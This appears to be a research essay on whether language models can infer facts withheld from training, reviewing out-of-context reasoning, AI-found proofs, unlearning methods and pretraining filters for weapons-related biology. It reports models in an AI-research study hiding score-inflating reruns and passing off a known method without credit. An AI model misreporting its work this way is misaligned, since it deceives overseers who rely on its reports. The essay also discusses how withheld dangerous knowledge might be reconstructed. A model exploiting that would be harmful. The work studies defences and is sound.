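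The fine-tuned models could often invert a function, supplying an input that would produce a given output, although the training data only went from input to output and inverting functions did nothing to lower the loss. This looks like a counterexample to the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the curse does not apply because the functions are simple, unlike an arbitrary pairing of a name with a film, and because the models had learned how to invert them in pretraining. The same reasoning applies to the French food example. Once training has linked a code to a familiar concept, the model can use whatever else it knows about that concept, even if that knowledge never helped it predict the training data.

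A model can also fail to infer the hidden fact even when inferring it would bring a large benefit. When Wang and colleagues put adapters on all of Gemma's layers, the model scored close to zero on the test questions for cities and functions. They think it probably overfitted the training data. A model can lower its loss by getting better at producing distances without connecting the code to the name "Paris". Which solution it finds seems to depend on the details of training.

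Models sometimes also learn implied facts that bring no direct benefit. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that associations with related facts can help with reversals, since models did worse when the researchers removed most of these associations. They suggest that associations also explain an earlier result. In that work, a model learned that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, and then replied in German when asked to respond as Latent's AI. The hypothesis also does not apply to facts that a model combines only when asked, as Llama did with an invented person's favourite programming language and the release year of Scala.

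### Inferring the cause from its effects

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can infer the most likely explanation for an observation, which philosophers call abduction. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put such replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

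GPT-4o identified itself as Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more replies in German. But it did so 49% of the time with no replies, so the evidence is weaker than the 84% suggests. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies in which many words began with vowels. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the loss-based explanation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. Recognising Axolotl's habit would help the model predict later replies, so under the hypothesis, training should favour recognising it. The model trained on the descriptions did learn faster. Half its words began with vowels after four rounds, while a model without that training took seven rounds to reach the same level. But the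 model trained on the descriptions called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, and by the sixth it did so less often than at the start. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting the descriptions.

This is weaker evidence about withholding than the city task, because the training data stated what each chatbot does. It suggests that a model can sometimes use a user's observations to name something it has only read about, even though the reversal curse might have prevented this.

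### Which withheld facts are at risk

The withheld facts most at risk of being inferred are those that would help a model predict many of the retained documents. Nora Feld's birthplace, Trieste, would be at risk if the corpus kept hundreds of her letters, with train times home, remarks about the wind and words of the local dialect. Knowing where she was born would make all of these easier to predict, even if no letter mentioned it. The risk would be lower if the only clues were the two sentences about the Aldous Observatory, because her birthplace would then help predict a few words at most.

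In dangerous subjects, this kind of inference could reveal an ingredient's identity if many papers used only a code name for it but reported its measured properties. It could also reveal a general rule about which changes to a molecule make it more toxic, if the retained papers gave enough results that follow the rule. It would not reveal a temperature that somebody found by trial and error and that no retained measurement depends on. The experiments don't show whether a model could infer a long procedure whose steps depend on one another, but GPT-3.5's trouble with combining just two functions suggests that doing so would have been far beyond the models of 2024.

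A consistent name probably matters as well. Every statement about Paris used the code City 50337, so all the training updates could strengthen the same link. Real documents may refer to a withheld substance by several names or only describe it, which is closer to the mixture task, where the models did poorly.

Real corpora contain plenty of text about well-known subjects. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) counted city names in a one-billion-token sample of web text. Ten large Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times and ten Chinese ones 15,235 times, an average of about 2,700 and 1,500 mentions per city. At those rates, a city reaches 5,045 mentions within two to four billion tokens, and developers train models on trillions of tokens. But most mentions would not help a model infer where the city is, and obscure subjects are mentioned far less often.

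The hints would also be much more diluted than in the experiments, where the fine-tuning data contained only hints. If each of the 5,045 statements were 50 tokens long, together they would make up about one in every four million tokens of a trillion-token corpus. Treutlein and colleagues expect that so much unrelated text could make the inference harder, but that more variety in the relevant text could make it easier.

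A few hundred examples are enough for models to learn some hidden patterns. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the models then expressed similar politics on very different subjects. However, those 200 examples made up the entire fine-tuning set, and a general slant is easier to pick up than the identity of one city. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of statements that would reveal a city. An ideal reader needs only about three, so a more capable model could in principle manage with far fewer than 5,045.

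## Findings absent from the training data that models did or did not reach

Treutlein and colleagues had to invent the name City 50337 to be sure that no document identified it as Paris. Researchers can have the same assurance about a real fact if it was discovered after the model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training text. A model that reaches such a fact has gone beyond its training data. Most of the known successes are in mathematics.

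### Theorems as implied facts

A theorem follows from axioms and definitions that are in any large training set. Let F be the answer to whether a conjecture is true. If the axioms settle the question and the training data D contain them, then H(F|D) = 0, and the information bound does not put F out of reach. To someone who thinks both answers equally likely, F carries one bit of information, but mathematicians can take decades to find it. A model could guess F correctly half the time, so only a proof counts as reaching it.

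djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models. A passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) extends the count to the top 300. Of the 95 problems resolved in 2026, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88, and people alone resolved seven.

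Counterexamples, which can need only a lucky search, made up about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

These counts leave out the problems that AI systems tried and failed to solve. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model behind OpenAI's October 2026 release attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. The computation for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

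Whether a 6% success rate is reassuring depends on how many different findings would meet a user's needs. A user who needs one particular finding will usually fail. But if any of 40 findings would suffice, and a model has an independent 6% chance of reaching each, its chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. Nobody has shown that success rates on mathematical problems carry over to dangerous subjects, and real routes to the same goal probably succeed or fail together more often than this calculation assumes.

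### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. They reduced the question to a conjecture about polynomials, which they posed in 2009.

After T reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. For example, take

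f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02, and the same goes for x₂.

The conjecture was that if such a polynomial varies by more than a trivial amount, some bit has an influence that isn't tiny, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, substitute its value and repeat. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is nearly constant, and the ordinary computer can estimate how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes.

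Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls researchers who built their whole programmes around the conjecture, and an attempted proof in 2019 that turned out to be wrong. A correct proof is very unlikely to have been in the literature already, because so many specialists were looking for one.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system completed the proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. The final version shows that a polynomial of degree d with constant variance has a bit whose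 influence is at least about 1/d⁶.

Four researchers who had proved a special case in August 2026 also went through the proof and wrote an explanation of it for other experts. Aaronson had not yet worked through the argument himself, but he accepts it because it has a Lean certificate and these four researchers have gone through it.

The proof builds on published ideas, including work by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang and by David Reimer. It resembles the two sentences about Nora Feld and the observatory in that respect, but with far more premises and steps. OpenAI's October release did not include this conjecture, although Aaronson assumes that the company had tried it. If he is right, one frontier system failed at an inference that another completed at about the same time. A failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that an implied fact will stay out of reach.

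### What the systems had besides their weights

PSI's run lasted days and used many instances of the model inside PSI's own software, and Aaronson does not know how much that software contributed, so the result does not measure what one model can do from its weights. OpenAI seems to have needed a less elaborate setup. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the company attributes almost all of its 372 results to a single agent working from a single prompt. Even so, Leech and colleagues estimate that the output was roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result, whereas the models in the two-hop tests had to answer immediately.

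A proof checker doesn't raise the information bound, because the axioms already determine its results. It does increase the usable information, because a system that can reject wrong steps can try many more of them. A literature search can raise the bound by bringing in premises that a developer withheld from training.

### A training method that two models did not find

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on machine learning, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. The standard of comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and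 no internet access.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from rerunning experiments. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. In Owen's full report of the same title (2026), the figure for Fable 5 is 2%.

Missing information can't explain the result. A training method's performance depends only on the code, the data and the random numbers used, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power could work it out without running anything. The models could also run many experiments, which are themselves long calculations. The information bound therefore didn't rule out reaching SDPO, just as it doesn't rule out proving a theorem.

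Success is easier to verify in mathematics, where Lean either accepts a proof or doesn't, than in training runs, whose scores depend partly on chance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of a useless method is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above that method's true mean. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up omitted the reruns and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

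The study is weaker evidence for withholding than it looks, because models that knew about SDPO also fell short. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper, showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still did not match the original score. If a model can't use a finding it has been given, its failure without the finding is weak evidence of how much the withholding achieved.

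There was also only one target, SDPO. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted, so if SDPO were about as hard as those, two models would most likely both fail.

### Relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that withholds far more than one paper. He calls it the Einstein Test and means it as a criterion for human-level AI, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). A model trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes an earlier version from February 2026, with a cutoff of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 papers as the goal.

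The independent researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 to see whether it could rediscover light quanta and both theories of relativity, according to *AI凭爱因斯坦1911年知识能否在1915年提出相对论* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The item gives no results.

A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use today, and models trained on little text are worse at recalling and combining even the facts they have read. A success would need checking for leaks, because a single misdated book, a modern footnote, or a question written by someone who knows what to look for could reveal the answer.

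A cutoff date also removes more than a subject filter would. A filter that deleted every explanation of general relativity from present-day text might leave articles on navigation satellites, whose clocks need a correction that the theory predicts. Text written by 1911 describes far fewer of the theory's consequences. The best known is an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 and Einstein used in 1915 to confirm the theory. A model could therefore fail Hassabis's test and still reconstruct the theory from filtered present-day text.

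Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses the same historical case, general relativity, to argue that language models cannot pass the test. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, and induction infers a rule from many cases and results. Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by either method, because he had too little data for induction and nobody can deduce the premises of a theory. He needed abduction, which here means inventing a new explanatory hypothesis. Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but considers language models structurally incapable of forming those assumptions.

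The wave of proofs later in 2026 weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A proof is deduction from premises that somebody has already chosen, but finding a long proof requires intermediate statements that no rule supplies, and these also begin as guesses. The paper on the Riemann zeta function in OpenAI's release describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which Leech and colleagues treat as a sign of modest originality. Reaching many withheld facts would require no more originality than that.

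### Where withheld technical knowledge falls

Einstein's work shows that reasoning alone cannot settle some questions. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory roughly doubled that figure. Both figures followed from their premises, and it took measurements from photographs of a 1919 eclipse to favour the second. A model trained on text from 1911 would have had the wrong figure in its training data, in a paper by Einstein himself.

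Among dangerous subjects, flaws in published software are the most like theorems, because the code determines whether a flaw exists and a tester can usually confirm one by running the program. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI accounted for most of the increase in flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used open-source projects, but only a small share of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. Removing every report of known flaws from the training data would do little to prevent such discoveries, because a model can read the code itself when asked.

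The genetic sequence of a particular organism, by contrast, is partly an accident of evolution. General biology doesn't determine much of it, so somebody has to read it from a sample. If the training data contains no records of the sequence or of close relatives, the information bound gives real protection against a model working it out.

Much laboratory know-how lies between these cases. The laws of physics largely determine the temperature at which a reaction gives the best yield, so textbooks may leave little uncertainty about it for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. But the calculation is often too hard to do, so chemists measure the temperature instead. A model that can't do the calculation can't use most of what the textbooks imply about the temperature. Better simulation methods could weaken the protection this gives a withheld temperature, but they wouldn't weaken the protection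 for an arbitrary sequence.

A model can also help without reaching the fact. Suppose 1,000 combinations of conditions seem equally plausible for a withheld step and exactly one works. Testing them in random order takes about 500 trials on average. If a model's general knowledge of chemistry narrows the list to 20 that include the right one, the average falls to 10.5. This narrowing provides log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.6, of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify the right combination, and laboratory trials provide the rest. A test that asks for the single right answer would score the model correct about one time in 20 and miss most of this help. A user without a laboratory would still be unable to tell which of the 20 works.

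## Removing a fact while keeping the facts that imply it

A developer may decide to withhold a fact only after a model has learned it. Training a new model without the relevant documents is often too expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning, which edits a trained model so that it no longer produces the fact. Most tests of unlearning check only for the removed fact, but the model may retain other facts that imply it, like those in the two sentences about Nora Feld.

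### Deductive closure and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this problem a precise form. The knowledge base K is the set of facts that a model knows, each written as a triple such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). R is a set of rules, for example

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

In words, if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains the facts in K and everything that follows from them by applying the rules any number of times. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target fact k when

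k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R),

where K \ U is what remains. If the target is gone but the remaining facts still imply it, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial. A removal set is minimal if it blocks the deduction and would stop doing so if any one of its facts came back.

### The cost of several derivations

In the paper's example, the developer wants to remove the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. The model also stores the facts that Xavier is Camila's husband and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Deleting only the first fact isn't enough, because it can still be deduced from the other two by the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's. The developer must also delete at least one of those two facts.

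The table extends the example using two more of the rules from Wu and colleagues: a person is their mother's child, and someone whose brother is Camila's child is also Camila's child. Each row adds facts to those above it and lists every minimal removal set.

| Facts added | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|
| T: Camila's child is Wyatt | {T} |
| H: Camila's husband is Xavier; F: Wyatt's father is Xavier | {T, H}, {T, F} |
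| M: Wyatt's mother is Camila | {T, M, H}, {T, M, F} |
| B: Wyatt's brother is Owen; C: Camila's child is Owen | {T, M, H, B}, {T, M, H, C}, {T, M, F, B}, {T, M, F, C} |
| G: Owen's father is Xavier | {T, M, H, B}, {T, M, H, C}, {T, M, F, B}, {T, M, F, C, G} |

M is the target fact in reverse, so a developer must always delete it. In the last row, H and G together imply C, so a developer who deletes C must also delete H or G. The five-fact set is minimal even though smaller sets exist, because restoring any one of its facts makes the target deducible again.

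If a target has m derivations with two premises each and no premise in common, every minimal set of facts to delete contains m + 1 facts, the target and one premise from each derivation, and there are 2ᵐ such sets. If all the derivations share a premise, deleting that premise and the target is enough. The number of deletions needed therefore depends on how much the derivations overlap as well as on how many there are.

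### Four methods on an invented family

Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Deeply unlearning one fact in it can mean removing more than ten. They fine-tuned four models on the dataset, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, which makes the target answer less likely.
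- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the answer less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from the original.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to overfit the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- Who's Harry Potter also trains such a copy, but lowers the probability of the tokens that the copy favours.

Two measures describe the result. Recall is the share of a minimal set U* that the method removed, for whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

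recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|.

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model retains. For example, suppose a method removes T, M, B and G from the seven facts in the table. It has removed three of the four facts in {T, M, F, B}, so its recall is 75%. It has kept two of the other three facts, H and C, so its accuracy is 67%.

The next table shows average accuracy once recall reached at least 80%.

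| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5, 1.3 billion | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even the best combination lost 23% of the facts it should have kept to remove one target, though gradient ascent could remove only the target with little loss of accuracy. The lost facts were mainly related ones. With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

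The 80% threshold is also lenient, because if recall is below 100%, the method has not completely removed any minimal set, and the remaining facts still imply the target.

### Cutting the paths to a fact

Real facts often support one another without strictly implying one another. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a language model as a judge instead of fixed rules. They unlearned 200 real facts in each of two models, then collected the related facts that each model still affirmed. A stronger model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how well these related facts supported the unlearned fact. Taking related facts into account lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings.

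One model, for instance, had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still answered that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Those two facts make the lost one a good guess but don't prove it, because the architects need not have designed every building the company owns. A closure under strict rules would therefore miss this inference.

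Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, developed a method called DUMIC that finds supporting facts and removes only some of them. To forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, a model must also lose a fact such as that Arthur is Ron's father, because Arthur is Ginny's father too. DUMIC works in three stages:

1. It asks the model for facts about the target's subject, then about each person or thing it names, looking for paths to the target's object. It also reads candidate names from the model's middle layers, in case the written answers leave some out.
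2. Another language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. DUMIC discards the paths that fail.
3. It chooses the set of facts C that breaks every remaining path at the lowest total cost, Σ u(t) over the facts t in C, where u(t) is the model's confidence in t. This favours keeping the facts that the model holds most firmly.

The researchers tested DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using a graph of 4,122 facts from the Harry Potter novels. They chose the 100 targets with the most supporting paths. The table gives the results for NPO combined with further training on facts to keep. A path score of 1 means that unlearning broke every supporting path. The last column shows how many answers about unrelated nearby facts stayed the same.

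| Model | Facts unlearned | Number | Path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen | Targets and DUMIC's cut | 236 | 0.883 | 89.1% |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Gemma | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma | Targets and DUMIC's cut | 232 | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 19.6% |

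The cut needed fewer than 1.4 supporting facts per target and did much less damage than removing them all. But the Qwen result is favourable compared with those from the other four unlearning methods, where DUMIC left only 75% to 78% of Qwen's nearby answers unchanged.

Part of DUMIC's gain came from training on more examples. When target-only unlearning also used 236 examples, it achieved between a third and three quarters of DUMIC's improvement on Qwen, depending on the method. DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Its average path score on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, which is discouraging for anyone trying to remove a dangerous subject made up of thousands of facts.

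A model can get a high path score because it is broken. When gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, the path score was a perfect 1.000, but the model lost all the nearby answers and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

### Whether closure is the right standard

Both Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues asked edited models about the supporting facts one at a time and assumed that a model that knows them all can reach the target. Neither group asked a model to work out the target from what it still knew. This assumption can be wrong when a model must answer at once. GPT-4o knew both facts about Russ and Hay but did no better than chance at combining them without writing out its reasoning. Deleting one of those facts would not have made its direct answers any less informative.

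Relying on the model's inability to combine facts is risky, because the user can combine them instead. A user can ask where Nora Feld was born, learn that it was the city of the Aldous Observatory, and then ask where the observatory is. Wu and colleagues consider this kind of adversary. The target fact is protected only from users who don't know what to ask or can't put the answers together.

A model that can reason in writing can answer the same two questions there, so closure is the right standard. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that 19.7% of test responses still leaked relevant information in the written reasoning, although the model no longer gave the forgotten answer. The mildest leaks it counted were related facts and inferences, which a reader needs to reconstruct the target. *R-TOFU* (2025), a test built for reasoning models, also found that checks of the final answer missed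 knowledge left in the reasoning steps. The definition in *REDaCT* (2026) requires that the forgotten information not be "indirectly reconstructed through reasoning traces".

Closure doesn't limit the length of a derivation, though. A target that follows in one step counts the same as one that takes twenty, even if no current model could find the longer derivation. Wei and colleagues considered only paths of up to three facts. A developer who sets such a limit keeps more useful knowledge in the model, but has to raise the limit as models improve.

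In another respect, closure is too weak a requirement, because it rules out certainty but may leave a good guess. In Wu's dataset, children take their father's surname, so the name Wyatt Ross still indicates that his father is called Ross, even after the model has lost every listed premise. In terms of the information bound, H(F|D) is no longer zero but can still be well below H(F).

Deleting premises also doesn't guarantee that the model loses the conclusion. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to remove single facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then asked questions that depended on them, such as the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive. After negative preference optimization (NPO) and further training on the facts to be kept, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 66.8% on the targeted facts, but only from 98.1% to 90.0% on the dependent questions. The model may have stored some conclusions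 separately, or the editing may have blocked only one way of retrieving the premise.

Unlearning a fact in one direction can also carry over poorly to the reverse. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, trained Llama 3 8B with NPO to forget facts in one direction. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, the model scored 0.635 on questions in that direction and 0.209 on the reverse ones. This would be expected if the model stores the two directions as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest. Separate storage would make a fact harder to delete as well as harder to reverse.

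Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six kinds of indirect question. After task-vector unlearning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that require following a chain of facts, but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. After gradient ascent, accuracy fell more on the backward questions. Testing whether a fact is out of reach therefore requires more than one kind of indirect question.

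### From editing weights to choosing documents

A developer choosing training data faces the same logical problem. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) define a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. A model trained on no text about tigers would still learn every concept needed to define one. Removing the concept of stripes from the training data would prevent this, but it would also worsen the model's understanding of zebras.

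The choice of which fact to remove therefore matters as much when filtering documents as when editing weights. To withhold Nora Feld's birthplace, a developer could delete either the sentence that connects her to the observatory or every sentence that locates the observatory. If the observatory is famous, the first option loses far less, since hundreds of documents may mention its location and many other questions depend on it. DUMIC weighs each fact by the model's confidence. A filter could instead weigh each fact by how much useful text would be deleted along with it.

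In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that there is often no clear boundary for what to delete. A model trained without any pictures of Spiderman might still generate an image very like him. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue to prevent this would remove far more than intended.

Even explicitly stated text is hard to remove. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed passages that a model had memorised from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete about 40% of the passages word for word, because of near-duplicates, fragments and predictable patterns such as counting. A stricter filter that also caught partial matches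 reduced the figure to about 1%.

Unlearning and withholding damage other knowledge in different ways. Editing a model harms neighbouring facts because they share weights, and the 23% loss on Wu's best model consisted entirely of facts that did not logically have to be removed. Filtering the training data removes whatever else the deleted documents contained, which could be more or less. The unlearning results therefore don't predict how much other knowledge a model would lose through withholding.

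The information bound also gives withholding a guarantee that unlearning lacks. Most unlearning methods for language models only make an output less likely, as Bogen and colleagues point out, so the fact may remain in the weights.

A developer who edits a model can test which facts it has learned, but a filter has to work before the model exists, on a corpus whose facts and inference rules nobody has listed. Developers could use an older model to search for supporting paths, but it would miss many. On Gemma, DUMIC's search kept 1,376 paths, while a search of the reference graph, which covered only seven novels, found 2,794.

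Counting every fact that the documents imply can also overstate the danger, since a model may never learn a premise it reads only once. Wu and colleagues ruled out this possibility by training their models until the models had memorised the whole dataset.

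## Language models trained on filtered data

Researchers test the effect of filtering by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups did this with real topics instead of invented people. Ordinary web pages and scientific papers surely imply some of what the filters removed, so these experiments are the closest to the situation a developer faces.

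### A filter for biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind O'Brien's forum post. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on these subjects. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. The filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. For part or all of their training, some models used data filtered by the keyword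 search alone, with every flagged document removed.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. In the table below, MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of common sense and reading.

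| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Keywords only | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the last 9% of training | 34% | 27% | 45% | 58% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35% | 26% | 44% | 57% |

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing when the options were hidden, but still kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when the options were shown. Filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

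The remaining 9 or 10 points above chance could have come from documents that the filter missed, or from shortcuts in the questions. The models could also have used general biology to rule out wrong options, which would be a form of inference from the retained text. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite papers on these subjects to include false information, and training on the rewritten papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts.

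The researchers also trained the finished models further on related papers. The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pretraining. This is indirect evidence that the filtered models hadn't inferred the knowledge during pretraining. If they had inferred it but failed to show it, a little extra training should have brought it out, as it did in models that had learned the knowledge and then had it suppressed. But a model that relearns slowly may still have stored the premises and be able to combine them in writing.

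Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Filtering did not significantly lower scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics and general knowledge.

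The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large model given written instructions. When Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on the harmful questions. They suggest this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

### Removing words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a withheld subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers withheld medicine and tried to preserve biology.

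Rathi and Radford handled the medical tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still read the tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In removal, a meaningless placeholder replaced them. Rathi and Radford worried that a model might learn something from tokens it only reads. Their results suggest that it does, since matching the unfiltered model on medical text took about four times as much further training after removal as after masking. The reversal experiments also suggest this, because they show that a model can learn what follows a name without learning to produce the name.

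The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Those filtered by removal or masking also answered consumers' health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford measure the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

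A growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose that with computation C, the loss on medical text is aC^−α for an unfiltered model and bC^−β for a filtered one. The slowdown is then

S = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

If β is half of α, 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown 10 times as large. Rathi and Radford find that loss falls more slowly with scale in filtered models, which makes the slowdown grow. But a filtered model's loss still falls, because β is above zero. For withholding facts, the level of knowledge a filtered model reaches matters more than how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

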